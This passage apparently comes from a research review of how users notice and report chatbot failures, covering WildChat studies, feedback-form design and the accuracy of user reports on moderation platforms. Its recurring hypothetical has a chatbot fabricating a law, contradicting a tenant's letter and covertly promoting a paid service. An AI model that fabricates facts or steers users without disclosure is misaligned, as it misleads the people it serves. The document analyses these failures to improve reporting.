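WildChat's answers came from models that are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer the prompts from 2,000 of its one-turn conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. But some problems became more common. Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the user asked for in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% of the originals.

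The paper also reports that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. We can't learn anything about users from this result, because no user saw the new answers. Any failure in the re-run would therefore count as invisible unless it was mislabelled.

The fall in the failure rate is more informative, but its size is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof think Opus 4.6 could reliably find failures in WildChat because it was far more capable than the models it checked. In the re-run, it checked its own answers and those of comparable models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model acting as judge chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the problem unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed the user's complaint to fix it. A judge may therefore tend to miss the mistakes of a newer model that is similar to it.

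The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the main sample. If 41.7% of all one-turn conversations had failed, 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to bring the overall failure rate to 63%.

### How often users give feedback

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for user satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat conversations. The project's lowest published figure for the share of conversations containing feedback is 3.89%, or 38,992 out of about a million. That figure comes from *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little feedback. Much of the feedback was too vague to act on, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

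The 3.89% includes one-turn conversations, where feedback on the answer was impossible. Shi and colleagues found feedback in 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

The result depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 34 WildChat conversations by hand. They counted rephrased requests as feedback, along with requests for missing information, such as asking the chatbot to label an axis on a plot. In 30 of the 34 conversations, the user's second turn contained feedback. When they tested GPT-4o-mini on fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had found. Automatic counts may therefore miss many of the milder complaints.

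Users rarely click feedback buttons, even when their messages are negative. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, but their messages were negatively worded on about 7%.

| Source | What counts as feedback | How often |
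|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| WildFeedback, as cited by Sharma and colleagues | Feedback in any conversation | 3.89% of conversations |
| Nam and colleagues | Positive or negative wording | About 8% of turns |
| Shi and colleagues | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a multi-turn conversation | 12.8% of conversations |
| Liu, Zhang and Choi | Any reaction, including rephrasing and requests for clarification | 30 of 34 second user turns |

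A developer who relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will therefore miss most of the dissatisfaction that users express in their next message. Reading those messages would reveal some of it, but users who rephrase a request rarely say what kind of failure made them do so.

### Why people who notice stay silent

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and academic institutions. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks.

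Most of the experienced users had noticed many failures. They often reworded the request, and if that didn't work, they started a new chat, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves. One accepted imperfect answers and fixed them by hand because this was faster than further prompting. In a log, that conversation would look as if the user had either given up or gotten a good answer.

The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up. Some didn't know they could give feedback, and one said ChatGPT "never asked me to". The inexperienced users were the interviewees closest to lay users, but there were only five of them.

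The researchers sorted what they heard into four barriers to good feedback:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the goal, so the user has to keep restating it and eventually restarts or leaves.
- **Verifiability:** the chatbot supplies claims that are hard to check, and the user skips the checking.
- **Communication:** the user knows that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
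- **Informativeness:** the chatbot says too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

These barriers affect different steps toward reporting a failure. Someone who skips checking may never notice the failure. Someone who can't explain what is wrong has noticed it but can't diagnose it. Someone who restarts the chat may have diagnosed it but decided that reporting it wasn't worth the effort. The interviews can't show how common each barrier is, because the sample was small and people were recalling their own habits.

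### Testing a better interface

To lower these barriers, Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with seven extra aids, although the paper gives the total as six. Users could highlight and comment on passages, undo a step, reuse saved instructions and compare two answers side by side. They could also ask the chatbot to explain how it had interpreted their feedback, get advice on a message before sending it, or open a panel in which the chatbot asked questions to clarify a vague complaint.

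Twenty people familiar with chatbots each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT. The researchers coded each piece of feedback for whether it referred to the goal, said what to change and was clear.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly expressed | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
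| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The first two gains are large for a change that didn't alter the underlying model. Highlighting probably helped, because a comment attached to a sentence shows where the problem is. The system added highlighted passages to the user's message, so some of the extra length may be text the chatbot wrote. Because all the aids were available at once, the experiment can't show which of them worked.

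Better feedback took more effort. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and they rated their productivity and the quality of the results about the same with both systems. Ordinary users, who can leave whenever they like, might not bother with the aids.

The paper concludes that the aids made feedback both more frequent and better, but it measured quantity by the length of each message, not the number of messages. Participants also had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the aids would prompt a silent user to give feedback. It also didn't test diagnosis, since a user can specify exactly what to change and still be wrong about the error.

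### Which problems get voiced

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, partly avoided the problem of users saying nothing by requiring students to comment on every answer. They collected journals from 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney, covering 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students rated each answer as perfect, having minor flaws or containing major hallucinations. If they chose anything but perfect, they had to describe how they had intervened.

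They rated 82.2% of answers as perfect and only five as containing major hallucinations. The researchers then read the 172 interventions and coded what had prompted each. In 74.4%, the answer was unsuitable for the task, for example because it was too generic, too complicated or outside the scope of the project. In 16.9%, the student thought something in the answer was incorrect. Eleven interventions involved both problems. In another 15.1%, the researchers couldn't identify a specific fault from the student's account.

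People are well placed to judge whether an answer suits their purpose because they know what they wanted, but judging whether it is true may take knowledge they don't have. The journals fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody checked how many of the answers were wrong, and the students may have caught every error. The course also emphasised requirements and design over programming, which gave the students more reason to think about suitability. They also had a reason to rate answers as perfect, since they then didn't have to write about them.

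A developer reading the chat logs would have missed many of these interventions, even though the students had noticed a problem and acted on it. The researchers could tell what the student did in 149 interventions. The student edited the answer in 51% of these and rejected it in 7%, and neither action requires another message to the chatbot.

Users do complain about factual errors when they notice them. In WildFeedback, human annotators most often linked dissatisfaction to requests for revision or to factual inaccuracies. Among the ten most common subjects in Potts and Sudhof's sample, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that doesn't run exposes the mistake and many users have the expertise to object.

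Ratings are also skewed, though not always in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. By contrast, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite an example from their own earlier publication in which a system's ratings suggested 34% quality, but their corrected estimate of its true quality was 83%. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to rate answers about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones.

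Correcting ratings for users who say nothing requires information that the ratings don't contain. A low score could come from a poor system or from a good one whose satisfied users rarely click. In simulations, Morandi and Viswanathan's estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points when they supplied rough information about response rates, and by 22 to 33 points when they didn't. They define quality as whether a person would find the answer satisfactory, so even a perfect correction would count an unnoticed fabrication as a success.

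## How feedback forms shape the reported category

A user who clicks a feedback button may have decided only that something is wrong with the answer. The user then picks from the categories on the form, so the developer's counts depend on the form as well as on the user. For example, a tenant who notices a made-up statute in an answer could report it as "inaccurate", "not helpful" or "legal issue", depending on which options the form lists.

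Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Eight had no feedback mechanism for the AI feature. We can't generalize that share to the whole industry, because the researchers chose mostly popular products with a free English version and added others to cover more sectors.

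They then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to each assess three feedback tools. Finally, 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70 tried a prototype form. Five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay funded the work and employed two of the four authors. The study is good at showing where forms confuse people, but it didn't measure how often people picked the right category or whether one version of the form led to more correct choices than another.

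### Finding the way in

Most feedback forms start with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In the user tests, Frik and colleagues gave each participant an imagined problem, such as an inaccurate, biased or offensive answer, and observed how they would report it to eBay. Participants given an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily used the thumbs. Some of those given a technical fault, or a problem they considered serious, did not use the thumbs at first. They looked in menus for a report option or a link to customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Some thought the thumbs were a simple vote and did not expect them to lead to a form.

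A developer who counts only thumbs-downs may undercount harmful answers relative to unhelpful ones, even if users notice both equally often. Adding a second button may not solve this. When Frik and colleagues put a flag beside the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. The researchers recommend using the thumbs for every kind of problem and adding a "Report a problem" option in a menu, where some people with serious complaints had looked for one.

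Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs buttons rated the generated item or the whole feature, even when only one item was on the screen. A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was wrong, or that the user did not want an AI feature there. Some products hid the buttons until the user hovered over the answer, or pressed and held it on a phone. Some mobile versions had different categories from the web version, or no form at all, so two people with the same complaint could leave different records if they used different devices.

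Written comments can give reasons that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't, but fewer people leave them. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. It found that 76.0% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 62.9% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29.0% had written a comment. Some respondents came from an online panel screened for people who had submitted feedback, so these rates don't represent ChatGPT users in general. About a third of the 78 respondents who had used none of the three options hadn't known the options existed.

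Respondents who had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT were also more likely to write comments, although the association was weak. Developers who use the comments to interpret thumbs ratings are therefore reading accounts of what went wrong from a group that is somewhat more technical and less like lay users.

The comment-writers Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed most often gave contributing to AI development as their main motive. Expressing a social or ethical concern came last among the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design of ChatGPT's feedback features steers people towards reporting performance problems. This could be true, but the survey can't show it, because nobody saw a different design. ChatGPT's comment window at the time had checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless, so users could report harm. OpenAI had also publicly asked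 for reports of harmful outputs and run a feedback contest with prizes. Perhaps these users encountered more bugs than harms, or found bugs easier to recognise.

### What the list offers

Many products show a list of reasons to choose from after a user gives a thumbs-down. By May 2024, ChatGPT showed one where it had previously shown an open text box. Frik and colleagues found that all the lists had options for output quality, such as relevance, accuracy or tone. Only some had options for harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put them below the top level of the menu. If a product has no option for bias, the absence of bias reports is no evidence of how often its answers are biased.

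None of the feedback options that Frik and colleagues discuss distinguishes fabricating information from contradicting a source, and none is specific to manipulation. Users who can identify these problems would have to describe them in a comment.

The wording of the options can also be confusing. The eBay employees saw labels such as "Being lazy", "overactive refusal" and "text rendering", and struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". They work on AI products or advise the people who do, so lay users are unlikely to find these labels any easier.

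In the prototype, participants thought "unsafe" referred mainly to physical danger, not to online harassment or bullying. Some weren't sure how "Stereotyping or bias" could apply to a shopping site. Participants who chose "Stereotyping or bias" or "Harmful or unsafe" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues recommend merging these three options into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful".

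Merging the "biased" and "offensive" options would make the list easier to use, but a developer could no longer tell from the category whether an answer had stereotyped someone or sworn at them. The testing also doesn't show that people confused the original options, because an answer can be both biased and offensive, in which case ticking both is correct. The 13 participants were spread over ten imagined problems, so only a few can have faced each kind.

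The label "misleading" involves a similar trade-off. Many participants found it more widely applicable than "unrealistic", which it replaced in some versions of the form. In the tenant's case, it would fit the wrong rent, the nonexistent Act and the concealed promotion of a paid service. More people might find an option they were willing to click, but the developer would learn less from each click.

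Broad options can make users look better at diagnosis than they are. In the invented table of 100 reports used earlier to explain scoring, users agreed with the reference label in 63 cases, and 30 of their 37 mistakes were confusions between fabrication and source contradiction. If the form had offered one option, "inaccurate", for both, the same users would have been right in 93 cases. Chance agreement would be 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.686, so kappa would rise from 0.41 to (0.93 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686) = 0.78. Users' judgement would be no better, but they would no longer have to distinguish the two categories they often confused.

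To measure how a form affects answers, researchers have to give different versions of it to comparable groups. Survey researchers have done this for decades, but with questions about attitudes and behaviour, not faulty AI answers. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, studied a US survey in which people picked the most important qualities for a child to have from a list of 13. Some saw the list in reverse order, and people were more likely to pick a quality when it came near the beginning.

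This finding complicates a suggestion from Frik and colleagues to put the most used options at the top and perhaps reword or remove rarely used ones. They would keep options about harm and bias however rarely people use them. An option near the top will tend to attract extra clicks because of its position, and those clicks would then seem to justify keeping it there. Developers could measure this effect by shuffling the list for a random share of users. The effect may be small, since a user with a definite complaint has more reason to read the whole list than someone asked to rank good qualities in children.

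### One reason or several

The tenant's answer has four faults, but some forms accept only one reason. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guide, allows either checkboxes, which let users choose several options, or buttons that let them choose only one.

According to *Give feedback on responses* by the software company MobileAction, a user who dislikes an answer from its AI assistant can pick only one of six options. Three are "Incorrect or incomplete", "Safety or legal concern" and "Other". The remaining three cover answers that miss the request, technical problems, and the way the answer is written.

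A tenant using this list could put both the £980 and the Act under "Incorrect or incomplete", the advice about the locks under "Safety or legal concern", and the steering under "Other", but the form accepts only one of these three options. If 100 tenants diagnosed all four failures correctly and filed one report each, the developer would receive only 100 of the 300 applicable category choices, so average recall across the three options could not exceed one third. If most tenants chose the category for the locks because that was the most alarming problem, the false statements would hardly appear in the counts.

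Users might avoid this by filing several reports, but most of Frik and colleagues' participants did not expect to be able to use the same thumb button twice on one answer.

Letting users choose several options helps only if they realise they can. The prototype allowed this with rounded buttons, but most participants were either unsure whether they could pick more than one or wrongly assumed they couldn't. More of them understood when the researchers showed them checkboxes, though several still had doubts. Frik and colleagues recommend adding the words "Choose all that apply".

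Telling people to tick all that apply doesn't make them consider every option. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared tick-all lists with forced-choice lists, which require a yes or no for each item. In all 16 comparisons, people endorsed more items when they had to answer each one. They also took longer. An unticked box may therefore mean "no", or that the user stopped reading after finding one option that fitted.

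This is a measured effect on what people select, and none of the studies of AI feedback forms provides one. Chatbots shouldn't necessarily ask for a yes or no on every kind of failure, because many users would abandon such a form, and some of the extra problems reported might not be real. When Salvi and colleagues asked people directly about bias, some said yes even though their chatbot had described every book neutrally. A developer could instead show the longer form to a small random sample of users to estimate how much the ordinary form misses.

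### "Other", comments and compulsory fields

An "Other" option lets people report a failure that the designers did not foresee. Several of Frik and colleagues' participants asked for one. The eBay employees thought that "Other" without a text box would put people off, because it suggested that the company was interested only in predictable complaints. It would also be nearly useless for diagnosis, because a developer would learn only that the listed options did not fit.

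The label on a text box can discourage people from using it. The prototype's label read "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", and some participants concluded that the box was only for problems missing from the list. Someone who had ticked "inaccurate" would leave it empty, and if that category was wrong, the report would contain nothing to correct it with. The researchers suggest labeling the box "additional comments" and making it larger than two or three lines, since some people took a small box as a request to be brief.

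Some products require a choice from the list before they accept a report. One participant wanted eBay to do this, arguing that the word "optional" gives people an excuse not to answer. Frik and colleagues advise against it because a user who doesn't want to give details may leave without submitting even the thumbs-down. Requiring a choice also makes the data less accurate, because a user who has no diagnosis, or whose diagnosis isn't on the list, must either give up or choose something that doesn't fit, and that choice will look the same in the data as a considered one.

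Mistaken clicks can also be hard to undo. Some of the products sent the report as soon as the user clicked a reason. The prototype showed an "Unsend" link for six seconds, but many participants did not notice it until the researchers pointed it out.

### Filing the tenant's complaint

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users rate individual answers, but their help pages name few of the reasons in their menus. To report a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI tells users to tap the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* tells users to click "Bad response", after which they can add a comment and a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe". *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users to report hallucinations and other inaccuracies by clicking the thumbs-down and providing feedback.

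Claude's thumbs-down button opens a drop-down list of issue types and a text field for describing what was unsatisfying, according to Guideflow's third-party walkthrough, *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* states that organisations on these plans can turn off the thumbs ratings for their members. If Anthropic receives no complaints from a workplace, the staff may be satisfied or an administrator may have turned off the ratings.

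The table matches the tenant's four failures, where possible, to the options named on these pages. The menus in ChatGPT and Gemini contain other options, which may fit better.

| Failure | ChatGPT | Gemini | MobileAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent given as £980 (source contradiction) | Thumbs-down and another issue | "Bad response" and a comment | "Incorrect or incomplete" |
| Fair Rent Notices Act 2016 (fabrication) | Thumbs-down and another issue | "Bad response" and a comment | "Incorrect or incomplete" |
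| Advice to change the locks (harmful content) | "Safety or Legal concern" | "Offensive / Unsafe" | "Safety or legal concern" |
| Undisclosed promotion (manipulation) | Thumbs-down and another issue, or "Safety or Legal concern" | "Bad response" and a comment | "Other" |

Harmful advice is the easiest of the four to place. But "legal concern" is misleading for the tenant whose answer cited a nonexistent Act. To a company, the phrase probably means content that may break the law. A tenant could reasonably think it also covers a false statement about the law. The fabrication would then be counted among the safety complaints, even though the tenant understood exactly what was wrong with the answer.

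A reviewer can identify the wrong rent more easily, whichever option the tenant clicks, because Google adds the conversation to the feedback and the reviewer can compare the £980 with the pasted letter. If the tenant had uploaded the letter as a file, the reviewer might not have it, because users choose whether to include files they uploaded before the answer. Users with school accounts, or with work accounts that have Gemini Advanced, can't explain the problem in words because Google doesn't let them add further feedback to their rating.

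No feedback category obviously fits the undisclosed promotion. ChatGPT has a separate "Report this ad" option, which opens from a button on the advertisement. That might help someone who objects to a labelled advertisement, but the recommendation the tenant received isn't labelled as one. A tenant who suspects that it is promotional has to find a general option and explain the suspicion in a comment.

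The menu of reasons also depends on where someone reads the answer. If the tenant shared the conversation with a friend, the friend would see a different set, including "harmful or offensive" and sexual abuse, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Adding up the categories from both menus would mix answers to different questions.

### Separate routes for illegal content

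Companies often give users a separate way to report illegal content. In Gemini, "Report legal issue" is in a menu below the answer, apart from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to Google, Gemini in its Workspace apps has "Bad suggestion" for general feedback and a separate "Report" option for problems such as spam, fraud and illegal content. Frik and colleagues found that reporting a legal issue usually took longer than giving ordinary feedback, with more steps and far too much text. Their participants doubted that they or other users could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. Frik and colleagues suggest the label "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" to show that users aren't expected to be sure.

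Some forms do call for a legal argument. In *Report Content*, a web form for illegal content and breaches of the company's policies, OpenAI asks people who think something is illegal to explain why in detail and, whenever possible, to name the specific law. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. This is a lot to ask of the tenant, because the only statute they know of on the subject may be the one the chatbot invented.

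Putting a complaint option on a separate form changes how many complaints are recorded, as well as the effort of reporting. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social media platforms to accept complaints about content that broke certain criminal laws and to publish figures on them. In the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter, which had built the option into their ordinary reporting menus, each recorded more than 200,000 complaints. Facebook, which had put its form on a separate page, recorded complaints about 1,704 items. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in 2019, saying that its figures were incomplete and the form was too hard to find.

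Many Facebook users used the ordinary reporting tool instead, so their complaints counted as reports of breaches of Facebook's own rules. They presumably hadn't seen a hundred times less illegal content than users elsewhere. This comparison isn't an experiment, and the platforms differ in other ways, but few of those differences could plausibly explain such a large gap.

Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give people an easily accessible and user-friendly way to report illegal content. In *Prototyping Compliance*, Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam (2025) asked nine designers to judge a reporting process modelled on Facebook's. The designers tried to report hate speech and an illegal product while imagining themselves as a worried father or as a lawyer who reports illegal content for a campaigning organisation.

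Participants found the report option buried in the interface and criticised the legal jargon. One said the system seemed to be "talking to a lawyer, not a person who's just been harmed". They weren't sure how to choose between categories such as "hate crime" and "intellectual property violation", which the interface did not explain. They saw having to cite specific statutes as another barrier, and objected that the father and the lawyer had to follow the same reporting process.

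In this 90-minute workshop, designers said what they thought would go wrong. Nobody observed real users or counted wrong choices. Still, the designers' views agree with what Frik and colleagues' participants said about legal options, and if professional designers hesitate over the categories, other people probably will too.

### Asking what happened first

People who report posts on social media have more practice with report categories than most chatbot users, but they still find the categories awkward. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently reported a post, most of them from marginalised groups. They typically decided by their own moral standards that a post should be removed, then looked for the category closest to their objection. Few had consulted the platform's rules. Several found that the categories did not cover everything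 they wanted to report. One wondered how platforms tell teasing from harassment, and another wanted a single report button with an optional comment.

Users may pick the category on such a form that they think will get the platform to act, rather than the one they think best describes the problem. One interviewee thought platforms reviewed more severe categories sooner, which would give people a reason to choose a more severe category than they believed was accurate. None of the interviewees admitted to misusing the system, but one described hateful groups that reported people's accounts for spam or some other false reason to get them suspended.

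In December 2021, Twitter began testing a reporting process meant to spare users from having to match a complaint to a rule. Twitter asked them what had happened and then suggested which rule it might have broken, which they could confirm or reject. The company compared this to a doctor asking where it hurts rather than whether the patient's leg is broken. When it extended the process worldwide in 2022, it said that the number of reports it could act on had risen by 50% in testing.

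That is a large effect, but it is the company's own figure, and a report that moderators can act on may still be in the wrong category. The increase could have come from clearer descriptions, more people finishing the form, or better matching of complaints to rules. Only better matching would mean better diagnosis, and even then much of the improvement would be due to Twitter's suggestion.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a form for AI-generated images on a similar principle. In early trials with 11 members of the public, all of them struggled to say which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed a problem. One participant compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and saw that all the poor people were dressed in the same style, but couldn't explain what was wrong with that.

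Users therefore begin the form by describing what they observed, then explain why it could be harmful and to whom. They can add tags for the type of harm and the group affected, or write their own if none fits. Next, they describe what a corrected output would look like. This can show what they objected to, even if developers never use the proposed fix. Finally, users can indicate whether the report concerns their own identity or people they know.

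In the main study, 45 students at a US university used the form to submit 164 reports of problems with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Thirty-one of the students said the form's structure had helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms. All ten professional evaluators of generative AI systems who looked at the results found the reports useful. They particularly valued the explanations of who might be harmed, but thought they would need tools to analyse large numbers of such long answers.

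Deng and colleagues also recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, 80% of them said they could understand why the reporter considered the output harmful. This figure measures how clear the reports were, not whether the tags were right. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret. In a few cases, the researchers understood the complaint but most crowdworkers did not, possibly because it concerned a group that few of them belonged to.

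Nobody used a conventional form for comparison, so the study can't show how much the order of the questions helped. The students had also seen a presentation about bias in AI images and could browse examples from earlier audits. Race made up 37% of the tags for affected groups and gender 32%, while stereotyping made up more than half of the tags for types of harm. The image generator may have failed most often in these ways, but students who had looked at many examples often submitted close variations on them, so the examples probably influenced the reported categories too.

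Some of their findings would not fit a form attached to a single answer. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three quarters of the reports involved such a comparison. A chatbot's thumbs-down applies to one answer, and the tenant who was steered towards a paid service has no second answer to compare it with.

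For the tenant's other problems, it could help to have the tenant describe what they noticed and let a reviewer or a program choose the category. "The answer says £980 but my letter says £950" identifies a source contradiction without technical vocabulary, and "I can't find this Act anywhere" gives a reviewer something to check. Writing a sentence takes more effort than clicking, though, and WeAudit's students did it in a 40-minute session set aside for the purpose.

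## How accurate user reports are on moderation platforms

Social media platforms have long checked user reports against moderators' decisions, and some publish the results. The *upheld rate* is the share of reports that moderators act on. It equals the precision of the reports if the moderators' decisions are treated as correct.

A user report can be accurate in three senses. The post may break one of the platform's rules, it may break the rule the reporter chose, or it may be illegal. Finding a post that breaks any rule is a kind of detection, while choosing the correct rule is a kind of diagnosis. Illegality is a separate test because platforms ban many legal posts and their rules may not cover every illegal one.

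These measures can differ widely, as figures from the blogging site Tumblr show. Its users sent 105 reports of illegal content in the first half of 2025. According to the *Transparency Report Update* (2025) from Tumblr's owner, Automattic, 76% of them concerned content that broke some rule, up from 56% in the previous six months. Automattic also gave outcomes for two categories as percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

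| Category the user chose | Reports | Upheld in that category | Acted on for another violation | Blocked only in some places | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 40 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Terrorism | 16 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

If any action counts as success, the terrorism reports were nearly as accurate as the hate speech reports (75% compared with 85%). If the user's category also has to be right, accuracy falls to 0% for terrorism and 75% for hate speech. Across both categories, moderators acted on 46 of 56 reports but upheld only 30 in the category the user had chosen. The sample is tiny, but these figures measure whether users chose the right category, which most upheld rates leave out.

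The posts that users reported as terrorism usually broke the rules on violent content. These users had noticed a real violation but may have had no way to tell whether a terrorist group was behind it. Automattic concluded that it needed to explain the categories better. Terrorism reports rose to 26 in the next six months, but Automattic doesn't break down outcomes by category.

### Yahoo Answers and Wykop

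Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, had human inspectors verify reports before deleting anything. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) analysed 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013. They concluded that a reported post was very likely to have broken the rules, even though the site let people file unlimited reports and did not penalise false ones.

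The evidence that most reports were valid is a correlation between the number of reports each user filed and the number that inspectors upheld, which was 0.80 for reports about questions and 0.92 for reports about answers. This shows that people who filed more reports tended to have more of them upheld, but it doesn't give the share upheld. If inspectors had upheld exactly one in ten of every user's reports, the correlation would have been 1. Most reports may well have been valid, but the published correlations can't establish that.

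In the same study, about 40% of the users whom Yahoo suspended had never received a flag. Kayes and colleagues suggest that moderators suspended some of them immediately for highly abusive posts, before other users had much time to react. A large number of flags also didn't prove that an account was abusive. Only about half of the most heavily flagged 1% of users were suspended, partly because people who post a lot also collect a lot of flags.

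*BAN-PL* (Kołos, Okulska et al., 2023) describes how moderators handle user reports on Wykop, a Polish site similar to Reddit. Users report 2% to 5% of the site's content, choosing from more than 20 reasons. Five of the site's 14 trained moderators, all recruited from its users, judge each reported item independently, and the majority decides. They find that 49% of reported content complies with the rules, so the upheld rate is about 51%.

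Votes of three to two are rare, which suggests that the moderators apply the rules consistently. Kołos and colleagues don't say how often moderators agreed with the reason the user had picked. They also can't say what share of violations users reported, because the five-moderator votes covered only reported content. Multiplying the two figures (0.51 × 2% and 0.51 × 5%) implies that between 1% and 2.6% of all content was both reported and in breach of the rules.

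### Ordinary users and trusted flaggers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish figures on the notices they receive about allegedly illegal content. It also prioritises notices from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators accredit for expertise in particular kinds of illegal content. The table shows the share of notices that led to removal or restriction in the first half of 2025, calculated from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025).

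| Reporter and alleged problem | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, intellectual property | 35% of 129,103 | 30% of 121,175 |
| Users, defamation | 16% of 189,747 | 21% of 89,722 |
| Users, privacy | 14% of 48,135 | 12% of 54,508 |
| Users, other illegal content | 15% of 286,903 | 19% of 149,594 |
| **Users, all notices** | **19% of 653,888** | **21% of 414,999** |
| Trusted flaggers, fraud and scams | 87% of 254 | 71% of 14 |
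| Trusted flaggers, hate speech | 76% of 79 | 59% of 27 |
| Trusted flaggers, bullying and harassment | 50% of 16 | 64% of 59 |
| Trusted flaggers, misinformation | 42% of 12 | 9% of 11 |
| **Trusted flaggers, all notices** | **79% of 401** | **59% of 211** |

Trusted flaggers look three or four times as accurate as ordinary users, but their totals leave out 339 reports that Meta could not assign to either service because of a technical problem. None of those reports led to action. Including them lowers the trusted flaggers' upheld rate across both services from 72% to 46%, which is still more than double the 20% for ordinary users.

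Most notices from trusted flaggers on Facebook were about fraud, whereas most notices from users were about defamation or fell under "other illegal content". Meta doesn't publish users' results for fraud or hate speech separately, so nobody outside the company can compare the two groups on the same kind of post.

Fewer than 1% of users' notices on either service led Meta to restrict a post for being illegal, and none of the trusted flaggers' notices in the tables did. Some of the others may still have been right about the law, because Meta checks a post against its own policies first and considers its legality only if the post passes. An illegal post that also breaks a policy therefore counts as a policy violation. Meta doesn't say which policy was broken, so the figures can't show whether the sender chose the right category.

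Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven trusted flaggers about how they work. The organisations collect screenshots and links, stay within the area their accreditation covers, and try to meet each platform's requirements. One has two people check every case and spent more than 200 hours getting accredited. A regulator can withdraw trusted flagger status from an organisation that submits inaccurate notices. Ordinary users don't have this preparation or this incentive to be careful.

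A report's chance of success also depends on its subject. One interviewee whose organisation had a very high success rate said intellectual property was "a little more black and white" than political content. This fits the figures for ordinary users, who did best on intellectual property on both of Meta's services.

Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notifications in 2025 and had 97% of the content removed, according to Better Internet for Kids. The removal rate for child protection was 99.88%. On Instagram, Meta acted on 29 of 47 trusted-flagger notices about child exploitation imagery in the first half of 2025. The published counts don't explain the difference. Point de Contact's figures cover many more notifications, and flaggers may differ in which platforms they contact and how certain they are before sending a notice.

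Reports by ordinary users, not just specialists, can have high upheld rates. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026) covers reports by users of the social app in Saudi Arabia during the second half of 2025. About 70% of 7.1 million reports led to action, ranging from 59% for sharing personal information to 72% for dating and sexual content. Jodel groups these outcomes by the reason the user selected but doesn't say whether the action was for the same reason.

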